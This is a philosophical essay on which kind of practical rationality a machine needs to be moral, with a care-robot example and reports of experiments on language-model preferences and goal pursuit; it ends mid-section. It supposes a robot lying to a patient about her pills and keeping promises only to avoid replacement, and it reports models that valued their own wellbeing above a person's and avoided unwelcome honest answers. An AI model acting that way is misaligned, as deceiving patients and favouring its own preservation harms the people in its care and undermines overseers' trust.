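# Which kind of rationality does a machine need in order to be moral?

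## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Machine ethics, a field shared by philosophy and computer science, studies whether machines can act morally and how people might build ones that do. Practical rationality, the capacity to work out what to do and to act on the answer, is central to many accounts of moral agency. Philosophers disagree about what that capacity consists of. Some take it to be skill in getting whatever one wants. Others think it includes a concern for one's own survival and benefit, respect for principles that hold for everyone, or the emotions and learned habits of a human being. A machine might have one of these and lack the rest, so whether it could be moral depends partly on which of them morality requires.

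### A promise kept at a cost

Suppose a care robot works the evening shift in a nursing home. Its assigned task is to bring medication to twenty rooms by nine o'clock. At seven it tells a patient, Ruth, that it will come back at eight to help her telephone her son. By eight it is running late, and going back will mean that three rooms get their medication after the deadline. The delay will harm nobody, but it will count against the robot's record. It goes back anyway. (Designers face less tidy versions of this. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* considers robots that receive conflicting commands, or that must judge whether to dispense medication a patient has not asked for.)

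There are at least four ways to explain what the robot did. On an instrumental explanation, perhaps its goal is to get patients to take their medication, and it made the phone call because its records show that patients it lets down refuse their pills the next day. It would have skipped the call if the records had shown no such pattern. A Hobbesian explanation, named after the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, appeals to the robot's own interests. Ruth answers its questions honestly as long as it does what it says, and the home replaces robots that patients will not deal with, so the robot keeps the bargain in order to stay in service.

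A follower of Immanuel Kant would say that neither story makes the act moral. To act morally, the robot would have to ask whether it could will that everyone break promises when keeping them became inconvenient, find that it could not, and go back for that reason. Alternatively, the robot may have decided much as a good nurse does. In that case, it had little time to think, and the worry in Ruth's voice influenced its decision. It also knew from long experience how being let down affects people, and had learned from others what a promise is for.

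The robot does the same thing under each explanation, so the differences show only when the circumstances change. Suppose Ruth has dementia and will have forgotten the promise by eight, and nobody keeps a log of what the robot tells patients. On the instrumental and Hobbesian explanations, at least in their simple forms, the robot now has no reason to go back, unless keeping promises is itself one of its goals. On the Kantian explanation it still has a reason, because that reason never depended on Ruth's memory. It is hard to predict what the robot with a nurse's habits would do, much as it would be with a human nurse.

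### Practical rationality and artificial agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* defines practical reason as a general human capacity to decide, through reflection, what to do. Such reasoning is practical in two senses, because it is about action and because it moves the reasoner to act. A program that printed sound moral advice but did not act on it would be practical only in the first sense. The broader definition above leaves out the word "human" because the question about machines would otherwise be closed from the start.

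An artificial agent is a machine or program that selects actions based on information and goals. The care robot and a chess program are both artificial agents. A language model is a system trained to continue text. Developers now also use language models to plan and to act through software tools, and a model used this way is an artificial agent too.

These definitions are deliberately thin and leave open whether such a system has beliefs or intentions. Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that existing AI systems have neither. Without mental states they cannot act intentionally, so on Semler's account they are not agents in the sense that moral agency requires, though future systems could be. Semler defends this on two rival views of mental states. On the first, a system has a belief if it contains an internal representation that plays the role of a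 belief. On the second, it has beliefs if attributing them to it is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Progress since January 2025 probably makes the argument harder to defend, especially on the second view, because systems can now use tools to carry out long tasks, and it is hard to describe that behaviour without mentioning goals.

### Three things "morality in machines" can mean

Someone who calls a machine moral may mean moral conformity, which is doing what morality requires, whatever the reason. The robot conforms if it goes back to Ruth. A more demanding claim is that the machine acts for moral reasons, which means that it does the right thing because of what makes it right. The robot would then go back because it gave Ruth its word and she is relying on it. The claim may instead be about answerability, which is being a fitting target of praise, blame and demands for justification.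 If the robot were answerable and failed to turn up, Ruth could properly blame the robot and not only the company that made it.

None of these guarantees the others. A cash machine that pays out the right sum conforms without having any reasons. A small child who shares a toy because a friend is sad seems to act for a moral reason, but most adults would hesitate to hold the child fully to account for refusing to share. Adult wrongdoers are answerable for the very acts in which they fail to conform.

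Definitions of moral agency shift among the three. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes moral agents as those who are morally accountable for at least some of their conduct, which is answerability. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) quotes the entry's summary, which begins more loosely, with agents whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and then offers several readings of the phrase. On the weakest reading, an agent need only be able to conform to some of morality's external requirements, even if it acts only from fear of punishment. The strong reading, which Haksar calls the Kantian version, also requires the capacity to rise above feelings and passions and act for the sake of the moral law. An intermediate reading accepts agents who can act from altruistic impulse.

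A care robot that keeps its word only to avoid being replaced passes the weak test for moral agency but fails the strong one. Haksar allows that a weak sense of "moral agent" might include robots and corporations. In their survey of artificial moral agents, Cervantes and colleagues (2020) use a weak definition, under which a machine qualifies if it can behave morally or at least avoid behaving immorally. Arvan reports Kneer and Stuart's (2021) finding that people readily call the actions of simple AI systems wrongful but tend to reserve blame for systems that can understand what others think.

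The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a magazine essay of 2009, drew the best-known map of the possibilities:

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. Moor's examples are cash machines and the devices that warn pilots when the ground is near.
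- Explicit ethical agents identify ethically relevant information, apply general principles to varied situations, and work out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

The first two kinds reach moral conformity at most, but Moor writes that robots of the explicit kind act from ethical principles and not merely according to them. He recommends explicit robots as the target for research because they are interesting and possibly within reach. He answers the objection that a robot without consciousness cannot really be doing ethics by comparing it to a chess program, which plays chess well without being conscious.

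The reply works for conformity. It is much less convincing for acting for moral reasons, because we judge chess by the moves alone, and the dispute is about whether moral action can be judged that way. Moor also proposed testing a robot's competence by asking it to justify its decisions. That test is less convincing now for a similar reason, since a language model can produce a persuasive justification whether or not the considerations in it influenced the decision. Moor claims less about answerability. He says explicit agents would be causally responsible for what they do, and their owners could repair or reprogram them, which is how people treat a faulty lift. Semler finds eight meanings of "moral agent" in the literature and thinks that only Moor's full ethical agents fit the philosophical concept.

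### Necessary conditions, and capacities not in use

A condition is necessary for morality if nothing can be moral without it, and sufficient if anything that has it is thereby moral. We need a claim of necessity to rule out a machine because it lacks some kind of rationality, and a claim of sufficiency to conclude that a machine would be moral once engineers had given it that kind. The two claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. For example, a skilled poisoner chooses very effective means to an end, so skill at choosing means cannot be sufficient for morality, but it could still be necessary.

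Human beings make the confusion worse, since typical adults are the only uncontroversial moral agents we know. Semler warns against concluding that every moral agent must have certain capacities because those capacities are enough for moral agency in humans. People might rely on self-consciousness to be moral even if morality doesn't require it. Anyone who claims that a capacity is necessary therefore needs a separate argument, and some have one. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the Kantian argument for requiring an inner life is that moral effort, the struggle to do right against temptation, makes sense only from the standpoint of the one who struggles. On that view, robots are not moral agents, however well they behave, because they have no such standpoint. Semler, by contrast, argues that consciousness is not necessary for moral agency.

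Having a capacity also differs from exercising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who goes on reading a mystery novel while judging that they ought to get back to work. This person still has the power of practical reason but has failed to use it well. Haksar's entry contains a harder case, in which your family rescue you from a burning house out of affection, with no thought of duty. Kantians say the rescuers were not exercising moral agency at that moment, though they may have exercised it earlier, if a sense of duty led them to cultivate the right feelings. It would still be odd to conclude that the rescuers were not moral agents.

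So neither one lapse nor a long run of good behaviour shows whether a machine has the capacity for morality. People who have that capacity sometimes lapse too, and the cash machine has an excellent record without having it.

### Four conceptions of practical rationality

The four conceptions are as follows.

- Instrumental rationality is taking effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are.
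- Hobbesian rationality is pursuing one's own preservation and benefit, including by accepting and keeping mutual constraints that pay.
- Kantian rationality is governing oneself by principles one can will as laws for all rational agents, because they are such laws.
- Human-like rationality is practical reasoning with limited resources, shaped by emotion, learned judgment and shared social practice.

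These labels come from different debates. The instrumental conception belongs to decision theory and to arguments about David Hume, the Hobbesian to social contract theory, and the Kantian to moral philosophy. "Human-like" is a term from machine ethics, where Arvan uses it for AI that would understand and apply moral values broadly as people do, with a similar moral psychology.

*Introduction* (Cullity and Gaut, 1997), the opening chapter of a collection on ethics and practical reason, offers the closest thing to a shared classification of theories. It arranges them around three positions. Neo-Humeans hold that all of a person's reasons depend on what that person is already inclined to want. Aristotelians hold that practical reason recognises what is valuable, and that this value does not depend on anyone's choosing it. Kantians add that a rational agent must be able to will that every other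 rational agent in the same circumstances act in the same way.

None of Cullity and Gaut's poles represents the Hobbesian, but their rational egoist is similar. The egoist accepts that everyone has reason to pursue their own interests but prefers that other people not act on those reasons. Human-like rationality, like the Aristotelian pole, gives weight to trained judgment, but it does not include a view of where value comes from.

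The four conceptions of rationality overlap, so a machine could satisfy several at once. Almost everyone, including Kantians, accepts that a rational agent takes the means to its ends. *Practical reason and ethics* (O'Neill, 1998) locates the dispute in whether practical reason is solely instrumental or can also identify which ends and principles matter ethically. Hobbesian rationality can also look like instrumental rationality with one particular end specified. The interesting cases are those where the conceptions lead to different acts.

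### The prisoner's dilemma

One such case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a choice. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If B cooperates, A gets 1 by defecting and 2/3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1/3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. But if both defect, they get 1/3 each, when they could have had 2/3 each by cooperating.

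The numbers are a convention, and any others in the same order would create the same dilemma. Suppose B cooperates with probability p, regardless of what A does. Cooperating gives A an expected payoff of 2p/3, while defecting gives p + (1 − p)/3 = 2p/3 + 1/3. With these numbers, defecting is better by exactly 1/3 however likely A thinks B is to cooperate, so trusting B does not by itself remove A's incentive to defect.

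Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a government, is commonly read as a dilemma of this kind. Mintoff's *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation* uses this reading as an illustration. Each person does better by keeping the right to use force, whatever the others do. But when everyone keeps it, they get a fragile peace that rests on mutual fear, and all of them would have preferred the calmer peace that comes when everyone gives it up.

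Ruth and the robot could be in the same position. The robot cooperates by coming back at eight, and Ruth cooperates by answering its health questions truthfully when she would rather be left alone. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the robot's goals, because the payoffs have to include everything a player cares about. If Ruth's welfare were the robot's only goal, it would gain nothing by exploiting her, and the payoffs would be different. If the robot cares about nothing, it has no payoffs, so there is no game.

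### What to ask of each conception

For each kind of rationality, we can ask why morality might require it, and for which of the three senses. We learn little about blame from an argument that moral conformity needs good means-end reasoning. Some philosophers would reject the question as it stands. Deborah Johnson makes mental states a condition of moral agency, while Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require only that a system be interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

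We should also consider whom the requirement would exclude. Any credible account has to count typical adult humans as moral agents, but philosophers disagree about children, people with psychopathy, and corporations. A requirement strict enough to exclude every machine may also exclude some of the people we praise and blame every day, and its defenders would then have to say whether we are wrong to praise and blame them.

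Another question is whether anyone can build a machine with the required rationality. This depends partly on engineering, and the answer changes as systems improve. But if a conception of rationality requires free will that no causal process could supply, as the Kantian view in Haksar's entry does, better engineering will not help, and it becomes fair to ask how human beings came to have such free will.

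## Choosing means to given ends (instrumental rationality)

Suppose you intend to catch the six o'clock train and know that you have to leave now. If you stay on the sofa without changing your mind about the train, you have made a mistake, even if the trip was a bad idea. Instrumental rationality is the capacity to avoid this kind of mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent needs it and whether a moral agent needs any other kind of rationality.

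### The means-end requirement

The requirement of instrumental rationality is usually stated in terms of intentions. If you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you must either intend the means or give up the end.

Suppose the care robot intends to finish its medication round by nine and believes that it can do so only by skipping Ruth's phone call. It can skip the call, or it can accept that it will be late. It can't rationally hold on to the deadline while refusing to skip the call. The requirement is neutral between the two ways out. (The robot could also look for evidence that its belief is false, for example by checking whether a faster lift is free.)

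The option of giving up the end is important. Suppose someone intends to poison a neighbour and believes that only arsenic will work. If the rule were simply to take the necessary means to whatever you intend, rationality would require this person to buy arsenic. Because the rule also allows giving up the end, they can comply just as well by abandoning the plan.

Cullity and Gaut point out that the means-end requirement applies to people whatever they want, much as a rule of logic does. If you believe that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, you have to accept that the match is off or drop one of those beliefs, even if you want to play. Similarly, the means-end requirement still applies to you if you dislike the means or have no interest in being rational.

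### Expected utility

People rarely know that a means is strictly necessary. More often they have to choose between several that might fail. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, deals with this by giving each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action a is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent takes the action:

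EU(a) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

On this view, a rational agent picks an action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying vaccine and can take one of two routes. Route A leads to a small clinic, and the robot has a 0.9 chance of getting there. Route B leads over a mountain to a large hospital, and the robot has a 0.5 chance of getting there. A delivery is worth 10 at the clinic and 16 at the hospital, and failure is worth nothing.

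- Route A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Route B: 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8

So the robot should take route A. The choice is fairly close. Route B would be better if its chance of success rose above 9/16 (about 0.56) or if a delivery to the hospital were worth more than 18.

Now suppose that someone has contaminated the vaccine and that the robot's goal is to make as many people ill as possible. The roads and the odds are the same, but 10 and 16 now measure how much illness the robot would cause at each place. Route A still has the higher expected value, 9 to 8, so the robot should still take it. Taking route B would be the same mistake that the helpful robot would have made, although it would be expected to cause less illness. If the harmful robot is less rational than the helpful one, the fault must lie in its goal, which the formula does not evaluate.

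Expected utility also goes beyond the means-end requirement because an agent can have utilities only if its preferences meet certain conditions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, give the two basic ones. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. An agent that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no utility function, because the utility of x would have to be larger than itself. Such an agent is also easy to exploit. If it starts with z and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers, a trader can move it to y, then to x, then back to z, leaving it three pennies poorer.

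### The argument that moral agency requires it

The best-known list of conditions for action in the debate about machines comes from Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, who takes it from standard philosophical accounts of what separates actions from mere behaviour:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
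3. The internal states cause the movement and direct it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The movement has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that can benefit or suffer harm.

These are conditions for action that people can morally evaluate, and Johnson does not offer them as a theory of rationality. But Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, find in them an outline of the standard conception of practical rationality. They take it to include forming goals, holding beliefs, weighing these against each other and carrying out the decision. With a little reconstruction, Johnson's conditions support this argument:

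- **Premise 1.** A moral agent must be able to act, and not only to behave in ways that have effects.
- **Premise 2.** An agent acts only if its beliefs, desires and intentions cause and rationally direct what it does.
- **Premise 3.** Beliefs and desires rationally direct a movement only if the agent makes it because it believes that the movement will help bring about something it wants.
- **Conclusion.** A moral agent must be able to choose means to its ends.

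Premise 1 is plausible if being a moral agent means acting for moral reasons or being answerable. It is false if moral conformity is enough, since a cash machine conforms without acting in this sense. Floridi and Sanders would reject premise 2, because their conditions for moral agency do not mention mental states. Premise 3 seems to hold even when people do something for its own sake, because doing it still takes some skill with means. If you refuse to betray a friend simply because it would be a betrayal, you might have no further goal, but you still have to work out what refusing involves, such as staying silent or deleting a message. The argument therefore seems sound for the two more demanding senses of morality, provided we take "wants" to cover any aim.

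Johnson draws a different conclusion from the list. She thinks computers plausibly meet conditions 2 to 5 but fail the first, because they have no mental states. She adds that even if we could describe their internal states as mental, they would still lack the intending to act that arises from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires. Both think Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun. John shoots her and Jack doesn't, and Johnson attributes the difference to John's free intention.

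The example suggests that freedom in this sense is separate from instrumental rationality. If John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires, each option has the same expected utility for both, so unless shooting and not shooting are tied, one of them has chosen the worse means to his own ends. A machine could therefore be instrumentally rational without the freedom Johnson describes, and her case against computers depends on what she adds to the ordinary account of means and ends. Behdadi and Munthe observe that her appeal to a "mysterious" and undetermined element in human action also faces the standard objections to that view of free will.

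### Weak-willed and inconsistent people

A smoker who intends to quit, and believes that quitting requires throwing away the packet in the drawer, violates the means-end requirement by keeping the packet while still intending to quit. But the smoker is still a moral agent, and if they had promised a pregnant partner that they would quit, we would not excuse them for breaking the promise this way. If moral agency required people always to satisfy the means-end requirement, weakness of will would be a defence against blame, but we often blame people for being weak-willed.

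Inconsistent choices lead to the same problem. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people reverse their choice between the same two public health programmes when the description changes from lives saved to deaths. Someone who does this has no single utility function over the outcomes, so if moral agency required one, there would probably be no moral agents.

The smoker, like the reader who stays with the mystery novel, has the capacity but is failing to use it. The argument can therefore require only that a moral agent have the capacity to some degree. It is difficult to say how much is enough, but any threshold must be low enough for ordinary people to meet, so occasional inconsistency alone cannot disqualify a machine.

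### Trading systems and AlphaGo

Behdadi and Munthe wrote in 2020 that some machines already had this capacity, within limits. Their examples are stock trading systems, programs that help doctors make decisions, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. They argue that the abilities in question are dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond suitably to suitable inputs, and that a system can have them without being conscious. AlphaGo selects moves that raise its chance of winning, so it seems to meet the rationality condition for Go, and a trading system seems to meet it for trading.

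Johnson would reply that talk of a program's goals and beliefs is a metaphor. But even if we allow the dispositional reading, the program is still restricted to a domain. AlphaGo can take means to winning but can't give up winning, because it has no other end that could conflict with it. So it can satisfy the means-end requirement in only one of the two ways.

The restriction also matters morally. The care robot's problem arose because a promise about a phone call conflicted with a medication schedule, and a system that represented only the schedule could not have detected the conflict. A trading system can ruin people, but however good it is at trading, it cannot take their losses into account unless its goal or predictions include them. Language models that use software tools are less restricted, which is why recent experiments on their preferences and goals matter to the argument.

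### Whether it is enough

Skill at choosing means doesn't guarantee good conduct, as the contaminated vaccine example shows. It is less clear whether the harmful robot lacks a kind of rationality or something else.

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that the fault in such cases could not lie in reason. He held that reason is concerned only with truth, and that passions cannot conflict with it because they do not represent the world and so cannot be true or false. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer one's lesser good to one's greater good.

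Many of Hume's followers do not want to go this far. As Cullity and Gaut explain, Hume allows us to call an action irrational only when it rests on an irrational belief. He therefore cannot call the person on the sofa irrational, since they want to catch the train and correctly believe that they have to leave. Cullity and Gaut find this hard to accept, because it seems obvious to them that such a person would be irrational, even if the case never occurred. They also object that Hume's premise, that reason is concerned only with truth, assumes what he needs to prove. Neo-Humeans keep his idea that ultimate desires are beyond rational criticism but accept that people ought to take the means to satisfy them.

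If neo-Humeans are right, a machine with the right desires could be moral without any further kind of rationality. It might even act for moral reasons. Suppose a robot helps Ruth because it desires to help. Cullity and Gaut explain that, for a neo-Humean, the robot's reason can simply be that Ruth needs help. The robot's desire explains why her need counts as a reason for it, but the desire is not part of the reason. A neo-Humean therefore need not accept the objection that the robot is really acting for its own satisfaction.

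The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose argument Cullity and Gaut also discuss, accepts that everyone who acts has a desire to do what they do. But he thinks that sometimes a person first recognises a reason and wants to act because of it. If a robot could come to want to help Ruth just by seeing that she was in need, its engineers wouldn't have to supply the desire beforehand. Nagel's point shows that this is possible in principle, but not how anyone would build it.

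Philippa Foot applied a similar view to morality in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell us what to do if we have a certain end, from categorical ones, which bind us whatever our ends are. Foot pointed out that a rule of etiquette applies to you even if you don't care about etiquette, but you are not irrational if you then ignore it. She argued that moral rules might be like this too. Someone who doesn't care about morality and cheats is dishonest, but has not necessarily made a mistake in reasoning. If this position is correct, an agent can be perfectly rational in choosing means to its ends and still be wicked, and better reasoning will not necessarily make it less wicked. Foot later abandoned the position.

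The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related claim about machines in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. For example, we could improve the two delivery robots' maps and arithmetic as much as we liked without bringing their goals any closer together. The thesis does not imply that engineers are equally likely to produce every combination.

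Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argues in "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997) that the requirement to take the means to our ends cannot be the only requirement of practical reason. Her argument is roughly this. A requirement has to be one that people can violate. If your end is just whatever you most want at the moment, you can never fail to pursue it, because a smoker who lights a cigarette has shown that they now want the cigarette more than they want to quit. To call this a mistake, we have to treat quitting as an end they have committed themselves to, whatever they want at the moment. But that commitment can require them to take the means only if they have some reason to keep it. So the requirement to take the means presupposes a norm for choosing ends.

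A Humean can accept the difference between an end and a passing desire but resist the conclusion. Intentions are more stable than desires, and we can describe that stability without assuming that what people intend is worth doing. A smoker who lights up while still intending to quit has conflicting attitudes, and reconsidering and dropping the intention would remove that conflict, though the smoker may have other problems. The Humean can therefore say that the requirement applies to the combination of attitudes. It doesn't presuppose that the end is good, just as the rule about the rain and the match doesn't presuppose that it is raining. Cullity and Gaut suggest something similar when they note that the norm can bind everyone even though the reasons it supplies depend on a person's ends.

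Korsgaard can ask why anyone should care about fitting their attitudes together if none of their ends is worth pursuing. The Humean probably has to answer that the demand for reasons ends here. But even if Korsgaard is right, her argument shows only that a rational agent needs some standard for its ends, and the poisoner may have one, such as revenge or money. Kantians need a further argument to get from there to morality. Kant himself separated the capacity to set ends, which he called humanity, from the capacity to act on the moral law, which he called personality. Korsgaard's conclusion is also compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because that thesis is about skill, and a machine that violated every norm for ends could still plan very well.

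### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues tried to find out whether the preferences of language models are coherent enough for a utility function to represent them. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They put each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, which gave a probability that the model would choose x over y. Finally, they fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome has a mean μ and a variance σ²:

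P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. The better this formula predicts the choices, the more coherent they are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes contained a cycle. These models also gave gambles utilities closer to the expected utility of their outcomes than smaller models did. In a test of means and ends, the researchers described situations that could lead to good or bad results with stated probabilities, and larger models valued the situations more closely in line with the results they could lead to. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. The result was weakest in the test closest to action, in which the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting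 to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their own highest-utility option only a little more than 60% of the time.

Some of the utilities were alarming. Those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives and that the model's own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. If the numbers do measure values, the finding fits Foot and Bostrom's view that coherence doesn't guarantee good values.

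Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that they do. Philosophers have long pointed out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, so the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers turned 100 outcomes from the earlier study into seven-step ladders, with each step having more of whatever made the outcome attractive. They had models choose between each step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it never chose the ladder's outcome less often at a higher step than at a lower one.

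Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. It ranged from 10.1% for a model with no training beyond text prediction to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, meaning that it worked through the question before answering. The models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about the ladders. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model beat the largest both with reasoning off (54.1% to 41.3%) and with it on (74.3% to 58.6%). Reasoning helped all three sizes, and the smallest gained the most, rising from 25.3% to 58.2%.

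Ajayi and colleagues call the test deliberately unforgiving. A single different answer in twenty moves a rate by five percentage points, which can be enough to turn a pass into a failure. A more lenient measure, of how closely the choices followed some steadily rising curve, averaged 0.93 out of 1. So the models' preferences mostly go in the right direction, with frequent small reversals. They are far from fitting a perfect utility function but may not be far from the preferences of the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

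Models might also choose differently when their choices have consequences than when they answer questions about imaginary outcomes. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models pick one of two tasks and then start work on it. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. Some of the weaker models tended to pick the option in a particular position. Excluding the models that did this most weakened the correlation to −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the second figure could easily be chance.

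The models also had preferences that their developers had no obvious reason to train. They chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was boring, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. If these preferences are ends, they are not simply the ends that users assign.

Two further studies show that the answer depends on what researchers count as coherence. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models were consistent about the economic content of their choices, but that economically irrelevant features also affected those choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If the estimates were consistent,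 the gap between the prices of two items would equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the estimates. These are judgments about someone else's preferences, but they still matter for an agent whose job is to find the means to another person's ends.

### Whether they pursue goals

You can prefer an outcome without having it as an end. If you sincerely prefer that a foreign election go one way but don't intend to do anything about it, you violate no requirement of instrumental rationality by doing nothing. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences motivate them at all. They first measured seven models' preferences over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out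 choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

Promising a favoured outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Judging panels of three language models, which did not know what the prompts had promised, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could have done better work, because the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The models did respond to some consequences, since their work got worse when success would pay for something plainly harmful.

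The models may not have believed the promise, in which case they had no reason to treat good writing as a means. Or the rankings may come from the way models answer forced-choice questions and guide little else. Either way, the result weakens the case for inferring from a model's coherent preferences that it has ends it pursues across different situations. It doesn't show that models lack ends, since they may treat the assigned task as their end and the sponsor's outcome as background.

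Studies of assigned tasks give a more favourable picture. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to reach it. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

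A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and the model's measuring ability would allow 18. If the model reaches 17, its score is 2/3.

In the experiment, each measurement of a block's height was unreliable, so a model had to measure several times to find the tallest blocks. Models could do this well when measuring was the whole task, but often took too few measurements when it was only the first step in building a tower. Most of the eight models, all from spring 2025 or earlier, did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Encouragement in the prompt helped only a little. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the definition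 is now more useful than the scores.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the means-end requirement directly. The researchers had a fairly small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It also drifted towards the key in other runs, as 75% of its wasted moves went in that direction.

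The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model usually fetched the key because it needed it. The remaining 17% suggests that it also tended to pick up keys, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and these recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves broadly fitted that map. This is roughly what premise 2 of the argument from Johnson's conditions requires, if an internal map can count as a belief. But this result comes from one model in a simple setting, and the model performed worse as the grids grew larger and more cluttered.

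### What the condition admits and excludes

The condition clearly excludes systems that do not select anything. Johnson discusses a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. It explodes under enough weight, whoever is standing on it, and has no alternatives to compare. The condition probably also excludes a cash machine, because it follows fixed steps and would not look for another way to deliver the money if a step failed.

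Whether the cases in between pass depends on how we read Johnson's first condition. If it requires mental states in a sense that no computer can satisfy, every machine fails, even one that plans better than any human. If dispositions are enough, trading systems pass within their domains, and there is a good case that language models used as agents pass over a much wider range of tasks. A corporation that sets targets and changes its methods when they fail would also pass on this reading.

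A person needs very little to count as instrumentally rational. The smoker counts, despite the packet in the drawer. So does a toddler who drags a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits, although nobody would hold the toddler fully answerable for taking them. The competent poisoner counts too, and this condition gives no grounds for excluding people with psychopathy who plan well. A care robot would also meet it if its only goal was to get pills swallowed by nine, even if it lied to Ruth about what the pills were because that was the quickest way.

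## Keeping agreements out of self-interest (Hobbesian rationality)

A care robot that lies to Ruth because lying is the quickest way to get her to swallow her pills has chosen its means correctly. Thomas Hobbes would also have considered what happens to the robot afterwards. If the home replaces robots that patients no longer trust, a robot that cares about its own future has a reason not to lie. Hobbes thought self-interested reasons like this could support most of ordinary morality.

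Hobbesian rationality differs from instrumental rationality in having a fixed end, the agent's own preservation and benefit. Suppose a man burns down a rival's shop knowing that he will die in the fire. If ruining the rival is what he most wants, his choice can be rational by the instrumental standard, but it is irrational by Hobbes's. Hobbes also thinks that an agent living among others with the same concern does best by agreeing to limits on what everyone may do and then keeping to them. Most of the controversy is about whether it is rational to keep such agreements, since it can be in an agent's interest to make an agreement but not to keep it.

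### From reckoning to the laws of nature

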